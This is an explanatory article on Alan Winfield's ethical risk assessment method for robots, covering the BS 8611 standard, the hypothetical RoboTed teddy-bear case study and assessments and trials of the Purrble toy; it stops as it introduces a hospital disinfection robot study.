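# Alan Winfield's ethical risk assessment for robots and the RoboTed case study

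## What ethical risk assessment is and where it came from

Ethical risk assessment (ERA) is a method for working out what harm a robot might do to the people who live or work with it, and what its designers could change to prevent it. Engineers have long assessed machines for physical danger. ERA also covers psychological, social and environmental harm, so assessors ask, for example, whether a user might come to depend on the robot for company, or whether anyone can repair it. The roboticist Alan Winfield has done much of the work on the method. In his blog post *RoboTED*, Winfield (2020) ranked ERA among the most powerful tools a responsible roboticist has.

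Winfield is Professor of Robot Ethics at the University of the West of England in Bristol and a co-founder of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. He has co-drafted standards on ethical risk assessment (ERA) and transparency, according to Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148* (2026), a podcast on which he was a guest. A standard is a set of rules or guidelines that a recognised body publishes for common use. Winfield joined the drafting group for the ERA standard, BS 8611, in 2011, and the British Standards Institution (BSI) first published it in 2016. He also chaired the transparency working group at the IEEE, the international engineers' association, which published the group's standard as IEEE 7001 in 2021. It is based on the idea that people should always be able to find out why a machine made a decision.

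Winfield uses "robot ethics" to mean the ethics of the people who design, sell and use robots, and "machine ethics" to mean the attempt to build robots that reason about right and wrong for themselves. He has worked on both. His ethical robot used a simulator inside its controller to test about thirty possible next actions every half second, and would cut across another robot's path to keep it out of a "hole" on the laboratory floor. In 2018 he and his colleague Dieter Vanderelst reported that negating a single value in the program made such a robot aggressive instead of helpful. Winfield concluded that humans must remain responsible for a robot's behaviour, and that designers should build every robot to make ethical harm unlikely. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (2025), he called robot ethics a much more pressing concern than machine ethics because of how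 quickly driverless cars, assisted living robots and smart toys are arriving.

Winfield told the Swindon Science Cafe in June 2025 that AI itself does not pose an existential threat. "I fear human stupidity much more than artificial intelligence," he said. He described his own worries as "rather more down to earth". They included the electricity and water that AI consumes, the badly paid workers who vet violent content for the large platforms, and the case of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after reportedly becoming dependent on a chatbot. Similarly, he told a British Academy debate in 2017 that out-of-control superintelligence was a fantasy and that people should worry about the AIs deciding their loan applications and piloting their cars. Other scientists disagree, among them the physicist Max Tegmark, whose proposals Winfield discussed in Swindon. ERA is Winfield's practical answer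 to the everyday harms, but someone who fears superintelligence could also apply it to a toy or a hospital robot.

### From machine safety to ethical risk

ERA takes its procedure from safety engineering. In *RoboTed* (2020), Winfield and the roboticist Katie Winkle tried the method on an imaginary robot teddy bear. The paper describes ordinary risk assessment as a three-stage process. Assessors first identify hazards, the things or events that could cause harm. They then judge how likely the harm is, what its impact would be, and whether the risk is acceptable. Last, they decide on mitigations, which are changes to the design, instructions or use of the machine that remove or reduce a risk.

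A paper shredder's turning blades, for example, are a hazard because they could cut a finger. If the feed slot is wide and the shredder is in a home with toddlers, the risk is high, because a small hand fits the slot and the injury would be serious. The maker might narrow the slot, fit a switch that stops the blades when the lid lifts, and print a warning beside the opening, though the warning would not help a child who cannot read. Safety engineers prefer these measures in roughly that order.

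Engineers can already follow international standards for assessing safety risks, such as ISO 12100 for machinery and ISO 14971 for medical devices. Personal care robots have their own safety standard, ISO 13482. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), a paper by Winfield, Winkle and four colleagues, gives examples of the hazards in that standard: battery charging, robot motion, incorrect autonomous decisions, and people's failure to notice the robot. These are all safety hazards, so a care robot could meet the standard and still mislead its owner about what it is. The standard also does not cover robot toys.

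An ERA goes through the same three stages with a wider idea of harm. For the shredder it would add little, perhaps questions about whether the owner can replace a worn blade and where the motor ends up. It adds many more questions when a machine talks, watches, remembers faces or appears to care. In *Ethical Standards in robotics and AI*, slides for a talk at the Royal Academy of Engineering, Winfield (2019) sorted the unintended harms into physical, psychological, socio-economic and environmental ones.

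BS 8611 defines an ethical harm as anything likely to damage psychological, societal or environmental well-being. Anything that could cause such a harm is an ethical hazard. The ethical risk is how probable the harm is, given how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard.

Suppose a talking robot keeps an elderly man company in his flat, and its voice gives him the impression that it is fond of him. That impression is the hazard. The harm would come if he stopped ringing his friends, or grieved when the manufacturer shut the service down. The risk is the probability of that harm for a man who talks to the robot for five hours a day and sees few other people. If the same robot worked at a hotel reception desk, the hazard would remain but the risk would almost disappear, because each guest would meet it for only a minute.

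BS 8611 attaches severity to the exposure and defines risk as only a probability, whereas risk assessors usually attach severity to the harm. The EU's AI Act, for instance, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. An assessor who followed the BS 8611 definition literally would have nowhere to record that one harm is far worse than another. Winfield and Winkle's account of the second stage partly solves this by including the likely impact of the harm.

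### BS 8611

The standard grew out of a September 2010 meeting where two British research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, brought together people from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences to discuss robots in the real world. Winfield attended. The group wrote five rules, which went online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues formally published them in *Principles of Robotics* (2016). The group started from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics but rejected them. Asimov addressed his laws to robots, whereas the group held that any real law must bind the humans who design and use them.

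The five rules are short:

1. Nobody should design a robot whose only or main purpose is to kill or injure people, except for reasons of national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are the responsible agents, and robots should comply with existing law, including privacy law.
3. Robots are products, and their designers should make them safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts, and designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users.
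5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The group struggled most with the rule on deception, for which their main example was robot toys. Boden and colleagues welcomed toys that comfort people who cannot keep a pet, and they thought it acceptable, sometimes even desirable, for a robot to give an impression of real intelligence. But they foresaw that once an owner grew attached to a toy, its manufacturer could claim that the toy had needs or desires and charge the family for meeting them. They proposed guaranteeing users a way to "lift the curtain" and find out what the robot really is.

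A rule like this doesn't tell a designer what to do about a particular robot. By November 2019 Winfield had counted at least 25 sets of ethical principles for robotics and AI, 22 of them from 2017 or later. In his 2019 article *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI*, he wrote that "principles are not practice" and presented ethical standards as the next step. He called BS 8611, which incorporates the EPSRC principles, almost certainly the first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. He argued that every standard has some ethical value behind it, even if only safety. An explicitly ethical standard deals with stated ethical concerns and should remove, reduce or at least draw attention to the possible harm.

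BS 8611 centres on 20 ethical hazards in four categories: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. Among the societal hazards are deception, addiction, job losses, breaches of privacy or confidentiality, loss of trust, and anthropomorphisation (treating a machine as if it were human). The standard gives each hazard's risk, a mitigation and a way to check that the mitigation works. A trade-press account, *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017), reproduces one complete entry. The hazard is a robot's inappropriate trust in a human, and the risk is malign or inadequate human control. Designers should mitigate this by working from a model of appropriate human control and making sure the robot can reach a safe state. They check the result by software verification and expert guidance.

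*EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) gives more of the hazards, matching the results of a workshop to the revised edition of the standard. The five researchers imagined that Ari, a humanoid robot, could read loneliness in a user's face and offer to set up a video call, or could coach the user through stretching exercises. They asked what would happen if Ari did more than the user expected, or the opposite. The hazards they matched to BS 8611 include lack of informed consent, loss of human autonomy, loss of human control, dehumanisation, inappropriate trust, and lack of respect for cultural diversity and pluralism. They also found two that the standard lacks. One was erosion of confidence, in which a user begins to doubt her own feelings because the robot wrongly takes her to be lonely. The other was a change in what she associates with socialising, because the robot always offers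 it as a cure for something bad. The researchers were themselves the participants and acknowledge that this may have introduced bias, but two gaps from one short session are enough to show that nobody should treat the standard's list as complete. Winfield and Winkle call it an excellent starting point, but no more than that.

Under BS 8611, designers should also make ethical risks as low as is reasonably practicable, first through the design itself and then, where that is impracticable, through safeguards. As a general principle, a robot's ethical risk should be no higher than that of a human operator performing the same action. This comparison suits a robot that takes over somebody's job, but it is much harder to apply to a toy such as a talking teddy bear, because no human operator does the same thing.

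Winfield and Studley (2023), in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*, distinguish standards that a product can conform to, such as specifications and test methods, from guidelines, which require no specific course of action. BS 8611 is a guideline. Its foreword states that users should not quote it as a specification or code of practice and that nobody can claim compliance with it, although Winfield himself wrote in 2018 of manufacturers' "compliance" with BS 8611. A company can ignore most of the document and still advertise its ethical design without breaking any rule in it. All British Standards are voluntary unless a regulation or contract makes them binding, but with most of them a customer can at least ask whether the product conforms.

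According to BSI's catalogue entry for the first edition, *BS 8611:2016* (2016), the standard was withdrawn on 27 March 2023 and has been replaced by a revised edition. BSI's project page for the revision, *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, states that new types of robot had emerged since 2016 and brought new ethical hazards. BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023) lists changes to the standard's first table and to Clauses 5 and 7. These changes are meant to help users identify ethical risks better. In the 2016 edition, Clause 5 contained the ethical guidelines that draw on the EPSRC principles, and Clause 7 covered verification and validation.

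Lack of transparency is probably one of the hazards added in the revision. Winfield and Winkle, working from the 2016 edition, had to add it themselves, while Rainer, in *Stories and Computing*, includes it among the hazards in the standard. BSI cautioned on the project page that the mitigations may not be sufficient for all scenarios. The revision did not turn the guide into a set of requirements.

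Winfield concedes that ERA is essentially what research ethics committees do when they weigh the risks of a proposed study. The new part, according to him and Winkle, is that it extends safety risk assessment for intelligent systems to cover ethical risks. This modest claim seems fair, because a research ethics committee looks after the participants in a study, whereas an ERA has to consider everyone who may encounter a product, through to its disposal. But ERA has weaker safeguards. An ethics committee can refuse permission, and researchers do not normally judge their own proposals, while a company can carry out an ERA with its own staff and is free to disregard the result.

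### Harms, wrongs and risk

The main objection to the BS 8611 definitions comes from Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), three researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. In *Ethical risk for AI*, they quote the definitions from the RoboTed paper and agree that these capture major ethical concerns, but argue that the definitions lean towards consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its outcome. Other ethical theories put more weight on wrongs, which are acts that ignore people's rights or the respect due to them, whether or not harm follows. For example, someone who drives recklessly and hits nobody may have done wrong without doing harm.

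ERA can account for the driving example because an assessment takes place before the event. Reckless driving raises the probability of harm, so an assessor would record it as a risk. A harder case is a toy that secretly records a family at home and stores the recordings on a server, where nobody listens to them before they are deleted. The manufacturer has wronged the family even though nobody's well-being suffers and good enough security would have made such harm unlikely from the start.

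Douglas and colleagues think it is insufficient to count wrongs as harms. Violating someone's rights may hurt them psychologically, or lead to discrimination that damages society, and so fall under the definition. But following the ethicist Reid Blackman, they warn that equating wrongs with harms hides the cases in which one occurs without the other. And calling the imposition of a risk a harm does not properly explain why it is wrong to impose a risk on someone when nothing happens in the end. They also have in mind people who hand over to an AI the moral judgements they ought to make themselves, and systems that affect people who had no say in their use.

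Their own definition of an ethical risk for AI is the possibility that a stakeholder connected to a system may fail in one or more ethical responsibilities towards another stakeholder. To apply it, an assessor asks who decides about a risk, who benefits and who is exposed. With a driverless taxi, the company decides and profits, while pedestrians are exposed and have no say in the decision. The company owes them an explanation of how its cars behave. The ethical risk is that it fails to give one or neglects some other duty, even if its cars never hit anyone.

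This is the better definition for a philosopher, but it is less clearly better for a design team, which must first settle what everyone owes to everyone else and has no list of hazards to start from. The list of hazards in BS 8611 is also broader than its definitions. It includes lack of informed consent, deception and infringements of privacy, which most people would call wrongs. An assessor who works through the list will therefore notice the recording toy, but must then rate the hazard by the probability of damage to somebody's well-being, which gives the toy a low score. Asking who decides and who is exposed would help to correct that, and nothing in the method prevents a team from asking.

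The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* raises a broader doubt about framing AI ethics entirely in terms of risk, for several reasons. Some ethical considerations have nothing to do with consequences, as the CSIRO researchers also argue, and people disagree about how to evaluate consequences. Technical work on avoiding risks is not itself part of ethics. Some of the bad consequences are already here, so "risk" is the wrong word for them; the trauma of the content moderators in Winfield's Swindon talk is an example. Ethics should also offer a positive vision of a future worth wanting. ERA contributes little to that vision, because asking what could go wrong with a robot may lead a team to drop a function but will not show whether the robot was worth making.

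Winfield and Winkle treat ERA as one part of responsible innovation, a set of practices for steering research towards the public good. They mention EPSRC's version, the AREA framework (anticipate, reflect, engage and act). They also want designers to use ERA alongside values-based design, which starts from the values a product should serve. Winfield's 2018 list of what ethical companies should do included a code of conduct, ethics training for every employee, and risk assessments of all new products. He wrote that companies must act on the findings and should publish case studies of how they carried out their assessments. In 2020 he and Winkle published their own case study, an assessment of a hypothetical robot called RoboTed.

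## The RoboTed case study

Winfield and Winkle posted their assessment of RoboTed on the preprint server arXiv in July 2020. Winfield presented it at the fifth International Conference on Robot Ethics and Standards (ICRES 2020), held on 28 and 29 September, where it won the best paper prize. Winfield, van Maris and nine colleagues, including Winkle, later extended it into a book chapter, *Ethical Risk Assessment for Social Robots* (2022). The chapter leaves RoboTed's ratings unchanged and adds an assessment of a real toy, Purrble.

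RoboTed is a simplified version of Teddy, the robot bear in Steven Spielberg's 2001 film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* and one of Winfield's favourite movie robots. Because RoboTed is imaginary, the assessors could cover a wider range of technology than any toy on sale might contain.

The bear has five functions. It learns the face and name of the child who owns it and turns its face towards her. It responds to hugs and tickles. It tells stories, which she can interrupt to ask a question or hear a part again. It sings songs and encourages her to join in. It also acts as a child minder, letting her parents listen, watch and speak through it remotely.

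RoboTed has a Wi-Fi connection, cameras for eyes, and motorised limbs that let it shuffle and crawl but not walk. Software on remote servers recognises the child's speech and composes replies, which a synthesiser inside the bear speaks. The 2020 specification listed no sensor that could detect a hug, so the 2022 chapter added touch sensors.

### The thirteen hazards

Winfield and Winkle identified thirteen hazards in four groups and gave each a single level of risk. Four are high risk, eight medium and one low.

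| Group | Hazard | What could happen | Level | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Tripping | Someone falls over the bear as it crawls | Medium | Add a crawling sound |
| Physical | Battery overheating | A faulty battery or charger overheats or catches fire | Medium | Avoid lithium-ion batteries; advise parents to supervise charging |
| Psychological | Addiction | The child plays obsessively and neglects her family | Medium | Explore a "needs to sleep" function |
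| Psychological | Deception | The child believes that the bear has feelings for her | Medium | Keep language that suggests feelings out of the chatbot |
| Psychological | Over-trust by the child | She cannot tell whether her parents are listening | High | Announce child-minder mode and use the parents' own voices in it |
| Psychological | Over-trust by parents | Parents rely on the bear to mind the child | High | Remove the child-minder function |
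| Psychological | Uncanny valley | The bear frightens the child because it is almost lifelike | Low | Use a cartoon voice; involve children in early trials |
| Privacy and security | Weak security | Hackers take over the bear's sensors and controls | High | Use strong encryption and good password protection |
| Privacy and security | Privacy | Thieves obtain images and recordings of the child | Medium | Delete personal data immediately, in a way that auditors can check |
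| Privacy and security | Lack of transparency | Nobody can find out what caused an accident | High | Build in a secure local data logger |
| Environmental | Unsustainable materials | Production has a high carbon cost | Medium | Use sustainable fur, and wood instead of plastic for the skeleton |
| Environmental | Unrepairability | One fault ends the bear's useful life | Medium | Make parts replaceable, especially the battery; publish a repair manual |
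| Environmental | Unrecyclability | Old bears end up in landfill | Medium | Make parts easy to recover and the remainder biodegradable |

Most of the physical and environmental mitigations are ordinary good engineering, but they leave one gap that neither version of the assessment mentions. If the manufacturer switched off the servers, the bear would no longer understand the child's speech. A local workshop with a repair manual could replace a worn motor, but it could not fix this.

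### Addiction and deception

A child addicted to RoboTed would play with it at the expense of time with her family. She could also be very upset if the bear's face recognition failed and it no longer recognised her, and her attachment makes this more likely. Winfield and Winkle suggest exploring a function in which RoboTed announces that it needs to sleep. This would limit how long she plays, but it would not help with the distress of not being recognised, because a child can grow attached to a toy she plays with for only an hour a day.

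The sleep function also involves deception, one of the hazards in the assessment, although the assessors do not mention this. The bear does not need to sleep, and the EPSRC principles had warned about toys that pretend to have needs. That warning concerned manufacturers who charge families to meet the needs, whereas RoboTed's pretended need gets the child to stop playing. Children put their dolls to bed anyway, so the fiction seems harmless. A designer who wanted to avoid it could have the bear announce that playtime is over.

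The mitigation for deception is that the chatbot should never produce sentences such as "I like you" or "Why are you sad?" The rule changes nothing else about the bear, so RoboTed still uses the child's name, turns to look at her and reacts when she hugs it.

Some evidence suggests that this behaviour would be enough to mislead her. Sharkey and Sharkey (2010), in *The crying shame of robot nannies*, discuss the Hello Kitty Robot, which could recognise faces and voices, move its head and call children by name. They thought this might be enough to create the illusion of mental states. They also describe Melanie, a ten-year-old who took home a robotic doll and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, for several weeks. The doll seemed to make more noises over time, and Melanie concluded that it had got to know her.

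In another experiment that Sharkey and Sharkey describe, about two-thirds of preschool children attributed mental states to AIBO, and they gave similar answers about a stuffed dog. But they mistreated the stuffed dog 184 times and the robot only 39 times. A designer who only asked children whether RoboTed had feelings might therefore miss the robot's effect on them, and would do better to watch them play.

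Winkle later found that a ban on emotional language would be a mistake for one robot. *Assessing and Addressing Ethical Risk from Anthropomorphism and Deception* (Winkle, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2021) considers a humanoid robot that coaches people through exercises. In a laboratory study with 92 participants, people did more repetitions when the robot showed interest in them, or claimed to share their preferences, than when it kept to neutral dialogue. Another 121 people watched videos of three versions of the robot. One expressed feelings, another referred to having been built and programmed and suggested that the patient's therapist would be impressed, and the third made no social conversation. The team concluded that human-like behaviour was important to the coach's function and posed relatively little ethical risk overall, so designers should make it adjustable to the user instead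 of avoiding it.

The two assessments are compatible because a friendly coach gets a patient to do exercises that are good for her, while an affectionate bear gets a child to play for longer, which is the addiction hazard. But the second version of the coach could also be a model for RoboTed. A child will eventually ask the bear whether it loves her, and a ban on certain sentences leaves open what it should say. It could answer "I was built to tell you stories," which would be true and not unkind.

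### The child-minder function

Two of the four high ratings come from the child-minder function. The bear looks the same to the child whether it is running by itself or her parents are using it. She might tell it a secret, believing nobody else can hear, while her parents are listening. Or, when they are not listening, she might tell it something she wants them to know but is too embarrassed to say to their faces. Saraf, Cakmak and Roesner found a similar misunderstanding when they interviewed parents and children who interacted with two real connected toys, Hello Barbie and CogniToys Dino. The children were often unaware that other people might hear what they said.

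Winfield and Winkle would make it obvious to the child when the bear is in child-minder mode. The bear would notify her when the mode came on, and her parents would speak through the bear in their own voices. The notification is more important, because she can't recognise her parents by voice when they are only listening.

The other hazard is that parents come to rely on the bear to look after their child. Sharkey and Sharkey kept copies of customer reviews in which parents described using the Hello Kitty Robot in this way. One mother wrote that it occupied her 18-month-old for hours while she worked, and that she had found the child asleep around the robot at about one in the morning. The reviews may not be genuine, and Sharkey and Sharkey did not present them as rigorous evidence.

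They make a stronger argument about PaPeRo, a robot that sends pictures of the child to a parent's computer or phone. A busy parent has little use for such a robot if he must watch the screen all the time. Likewise, RoboTed's child-minder function saves parents time only when they stop paying attention, which is also when it becomes dangerous. A warning in the manual would not change this.

Winfield and colleagues therefore suggest removing the function altogether, which follows the order of preference in BS 8611. The family would lose little, because parents can also listen through an ordinary baby monitor, which a child would not mistake for a friend.

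The decision exposes a weakness in the ratings. If risk is only a probability, as in BS 8611, each level should show only how likely the harm is. Yet the assessors reject the child-minder function because of both the risk "and its consequences". The battery's medium rating looks like a compromise between likelihood and severity, because fires are rare but one in a child's bedroom could kill her. Separate columns for the two would let a reader see which had driven each decision.

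Removing the function also makes the mitigation for the child's over-trust unnecessary, since no mode remains to announce. The table keeps both entries, and neither version of the assessment includes an explanation. Some over-trust would remain because the bear would still send the child's speech to the cloud. Her parents would not be listening through the bear, as she believed, but she might be wrong about who else could hear her. A design team would need to recheck the whole table after a decision like this one.

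### Listening to a child who never finds out

If the manufacturer kept the function and a girl's parents listened every evening without her ever finding out, she would feel no embarrassment or distress. Under the BS 8611 definitions, this hazard could therefore get a low rating, like the toy that secretly records a family. The privacy entry in the table would not cover it either, because that entry concerns data theft.

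Sharkey and Sharkey object to covert listening itself. They accept baby alarms and grant that the guardians of a very young child usually have a right to full disclosure about her. But they see "something different" in covertly monitoring a child who thinks she is alone with her robot friend, and they cite her right to privacy under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child.

The RoboTed table handles this case well, though its definitions do not explain why. Respect for the child requires telling her when someone is listening, and the high rating makes more sense for a wrong than for a harm she may never feel. Covert listening can also do serious harm. Sharkey and Sharkey note that a child might tell a robot about abuse, and the robot might reveal this to her parents before the authorities hear of it. If a parent is the abuser, this could put her in more danger.

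### The ethical black box

If RoboTed hurt or frightened a child, her parents would want to know what it had done. Winfield and Winkle would therefore equip it with an ethical black box, a secure data logger similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. In 2017, Winfield and the Oxford researcher Marina Jirotka had proposed that all robots have one. *Robot Accident Investigation* says the box is called "ethical" because it would be unethical not to have one.

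*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a first draft of an open standard for the ethical black box, a data logger for robots. The logger records the date and time along with what the robot's sensors detect, what its motors do, and what its software decides and, ideally, why. Data passes only from the robot to the logger, so the logger cannot affect the robot's behaviour. The suggested default settings record movements and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and a camera image every ten, with further entries whenever the user gives a command. Once the memory is full, each new record overwrites the oldest.

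A log of this kind is in tension with the privacy mitigation, which is to delete the child's data immediately. The assessors propose storing the log inside the bear and keeping only the most recent few hours. Their text also limits immediate deletion to data sent to the cloud, a qualification the table omits, so the two measures do not strictly conflict. But a few hours of a child's voice and pictures of her bedroom are still personal data. If somebody lost or sold the bear, that data would still be inside, protected only by the logger's security.

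The draft standard allows a better compromise. Its fields for sound, camera images and the text of speech are optional, so RoboTed could record its own replies and decisions but not what the child says. Investigators would lose some evidence, because an accident may begin with a misheard command. For that reason, *Robot Accident Investigation* recommends that robots which take spoken commands ideally keep both the raw audio and the speech recogniser's transcript. This loss seems acceptable in a toy for a child's bedroom.

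Winfield and colleagues also expect the log to help explain psychological harm, but a few hours of records is short for that purpose. The log would show what the bear said just before a child burst into tears, but little about an addiction that grew over months or nightmares that parents connected with the bear a week later. Somebody also has to read the log, and *Robot Accident Investigation* pointed out in 2020 that social robots had no equivalent of Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. A family with a dangerous toy would probably have to ask its manufacturer what had gone wrong.

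### What the assessors concluded

Winfield and Winkle concluded that attention to ethical risks can suggest new functions, show how to modify a design, highlight the need to involve users, and lead designers to reject a function as too risky. The child-minder function is a convincing example of the last point. The table gives less support to the point about involving users. Only one of its thirteen mitigations calls for trials with children, and it addresses the uncanny valley, the only hazard with a low rating.

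Winfield and Winkle also credit the case study with identifying hazards that BS 8611 lacked: the uncanny valley, weak security, lack of transparency, unrepairability and unrecyclability. However, *Robot Accident Investigation*, which they both co-wrote, had listed the same five in May 2020, two months before the RoboTed paper appeared. RoboTed illustrates these hazards well but is poor evidence that assessing an imaginary product helps identify new ones.

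The RoboTed table also omits a step in BS 8611, which gives a way to check that each mitigation works. RoboTed does not exist, so the assessors could not run any tests, but they could have named them. For deception, a team might give some children a bear that talks about feelings and others a bear that does not, then compare how the two groups treat their bears.

Winfield and Winkle acknowledge that ERA is subjective and will succeed only if the team thinks critically and creatively about what could go wrong. They also note that there are no agreed measures of psychological hazards such as over-trust, and that cultural differences may make the same toy riskier for some children than for others. In 2022, Winfield and colleagues added that a company that adopted every mitigation might not earn an adequate return on its toy.

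Because of these limits, they don't want design teams to rely on their own judgement. A team should consult potential users of different ages, genders and ethnic backgrounds, and have psychologists or social scientists help ask the questions and interpret the answers. It should repeat the assessment throughout the product's life, starting in-house and sharing the results with user groups once trials begin. RoboTed's ratings had no such support. They are the opinions of two roboticists, and no child has played with the toy.

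Winfield and colleagues call ERA "the opposite face" of robot accident investigation. Investigators ask what happened, why, and what must change to prevent it from happening again. An ERA tries to prevent accidents while the robot is still being designed.

*Robot Accident Investigation* describes an imaginary case in which an elderly woman, Rose, falls in her kitchen and her assistance robot fails to raise the alarm. The investigators find that the alarm depended on the robot's connection to a hub in her home, which kept dropping out. They also find that a cleaner had been wiping the robot with disinfectant, which had almost certainly damaged its sensors. A careful design team could have spotted the first problem from the design alone. Few would have anticipated the second, but once investigators have found such a cause, the designers of the next robot can add it to their list of hazards.

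## Assessments of two real robots: Purrble and a hospital disinfection robot

Purrble is a small furry toy that helps children calm down. According to *They Don’t Come With a Handbook*, its designers spent two years developing it with children aged six to ten. They present it as a vulnerable creature that is often anxious. A vibration imitates a racing heartbeat, which slows when a child strokes the toy and eventually turns into a purr. The designers expect a child who soothes Purrble to soothe herself as well, without lessons or help from an adult.

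Purrble is much simpler than RoboTed. It has touch sensors on its back and sides, and a gyroscope that detects sudden movements. Winfield and colleagues explain that its program does little more than count points. A touch on the back adds one point, turning the toy upside down subtracts twenty, and the vibration changes with the score. The person holding it imagines any feelings it seems to have. Purrble growls and chirps but has no language. It cannot move around, has no network connection and collects no data, and nobody can alter its software.

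### The Purrble assessment

Winfield and colleagues believed their assessment of Purrble was the first ERA of a commercial smart robot toy. They left out hazards common to many toys, such as eyes that fall off and choke a child, because the developer, Sproutel, told them Purrble had certificates of compliance with product safety requirements. They identified two physical hazards and seven psychological ones.

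| Hazard | What could happen | Level | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | The hard battery pack hurts someone when a child throws the toy | Low | Thicken the fur over the battery pack |
| Hygiene | Children who share the toy spread an infection | Medium | Make the fur removable and washable |
| Disturbed relationships | The toy disrupts home life or worsens existing tensions | Low to high, depending on the family | None proposed without further study |
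| Dependency | The child becomes more anxious when the toy is unavailable | Medium | Limit time with the toy; add a battery indicator |
| Over-reliance | People use the toy as a quick fix and ignore deeper problems | Low to medium | Consider other kinds of support too |
| Nurturing machines | The child feels responsible for the toy | Low | Keep the toy from being too needy |
| Weaker interaction skills | The child spends less time with people and animals | Medium | Limit time with the toy; encourage other company |
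| Animal welfare | Purrble takes the place of a pet | Low | Consider other options too |
| Negative symbolism | Other people see the toy as a sign of mental health problems | Medium | Take care over how to advertise it |

The assessors found no privacy or security risks, because Purrble neither stores nor sends data. The environmental hazards were the same three as RoboTed's, all rated medium. Purrble's electronics were single-use because this made them cheaper to produce, and the assessors recommended replaceable parts and a rechargeable battery.

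The assessment of Purrble found that the calming toy could itself cause anxiety. A child who depends on it may panic if the batteries die, her brother has it, or somebody loses it. The battery indicator would help with the first problem. Limiting her time with the toy would partly defeat its purpose, because she should be able to reach for it whenever she is upset. Teaching her another way to calm down would probably work better.

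Some of the ratings are low only because Purrble was new to the market. For example, the assessors expected the risk of over-reliance to rise with the number of users. That makes sense as an estimate of the total harm to society, but the harm to a girl whose parents hand her the toy instead of asking why she is upset doesn't depend on how many others Sproutel has sold.

The table also omits deception, which is surprising because the RoboTed assessment included it. Purrble can't talk, but it works by getting a child to treat it as frightened. The entry on nurturing machines covers the child's sense of duty towards the toy but not the mistaken belief behind it. The pretence may be as harmless as it is with any stuffed animal, but the assessors should have explained why. They also left out lack of transparency, which was rated a high risk for RoboTed, although Purrble keeps no log of its actions.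 This omission is easier to defend, since a toy that can't crawl or speak is unlikely to cause an accident that needs investigating.

Winfield and colleagues drew particular attention to Purrble's indirect risks, such as family tension and stigma. These depend on how other people react to the toy, whereas RoboTed's psychological hazards came from the bear's own behaviour. For example, classmates might see a Purrble on a boy's desk, conclude that he is mentally ill and bully him. An assessor would not easily identify such risks from BS 8611 alone. Winfield and colleagues credited the discovery of these risks to co-authors with experience in fields including psychology, ethics and social robotics.

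Helena Webb, who worked on the assessment with Winfield and colleagues, explained that the exercise also included researchers working on Purrble. One co-author, Petr Slovák, had led the toy's original development. People who work on a toy and have watched families use it know things about it that outsiders cannot, but they also have a reason to judge it kindly. The chapter does not record who suggested each hazard or who set the levels, so readers cannot tell whether their involvement affected the results.

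### Trials of Purrble

Winfield and colleagues wrote that Purrble would need another ERA if it proved useful to people other than children. Researchers have since tried it with teenagers and adults. In *A socially assistive robot to support mental wellbeing in LGBTQ+ young people*, Williams, Rhodes and colleagues (2026) reported a randomised trial with 153 people aged 16 to 25 who had recently thought about harming themselves. All of them made a safety plan with a researcher, and 76 also received a Purrble. At the end of the 13-week trial, the Purrble group scored about three points lower on an 8-to-40 scale of difficulties in managing emotions. They also had fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety, but the toy had no significant effect on self-harm.

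These results are fairly reassuring about anxiety, which became clearly worse in 8 of the 76 people with a Purrble and 11 of the 77 without one. There were no serious adverse events. However, the trial did not test what happens when someone who depends on the toy suddenly has to do without it, which was the situation that worried the assessors.

The trial did find some evidence of a hazard that the assessors had rated low. Participants reported feeling guilty about not engaging with Purrble. The researchers reassured them that there was no right way to use it and encouraged them to switch it off. Participants may have felt some of this guilt towards the researchers, who had sent them the toy for a study. But if young adults can feel guilty about neglecting a toy, a seven-year-old probably can too, and she may find it harder to switch it off when it seems frightened.

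In *A Socially Assistive Robot for Outpatient Eating Disorder Waiting‐List Support*, Chubinidze, Li and colleagues (2026) report a smaller trial with 39 adults waiting for treatment in London. Twenty of them had a Purrble for four weeks. Depression followed a better course in this group, but changes in emotion regulation and anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups. Twelve participants answered a survey two months later, by which time the comparison group had also received the toy. Two found it childish or juvenile, and one of them wrote, "My needs are beyond a Purrble." Ten planned to keep using it, including one who had named it Zazu and had "never stopped using" it, which shows attachment, though not necessarily dependency.

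The last comment is relevant to over-reliance, a risk for health services as well as families. Williams and colleagues put the wholesale price of a Purrble at about £25 and the average hospital cost of one episode of self-harm at about £809. Both research teams propose the toy as an addition to treatment, but a service with a long waiting list might be tempted to use it as a substitute.

Neither trial gave the comparison group an ordinary soft toy, so some of the benefit may have come from having something to cuddle. Everyone also knew who had received a Purrble. Slovák co-authored both studies, so results from a team with no connection to the toy would be useful.

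There is less evidence about children, for whom Slovák and his colleagues designed Purrble. In an interview in *Design not Lost in Translation* (2021), a mother said her daughter cuddled the toy and took it to show her friends, then lost interest after a few days despite encouragement. This is the opposite of dependency, but it is only one family's experience. *An In Situ, Child-Led Intervention to Promote Emotion Regulation Competence* describes a planned trial with 134 children aged 8 to 10 whose parents had reported difficulties. Researchers in a trial like this could study dependency directly by asking how the children cope on a day without the toy.

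### The hospital disinfection robot

In *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot* (2023), McGinn, Scott and colleagues, including Winfield, assessed a robot that was entering service in the radiology department of a European hospital. They used an ethics canvas first and then ERA.

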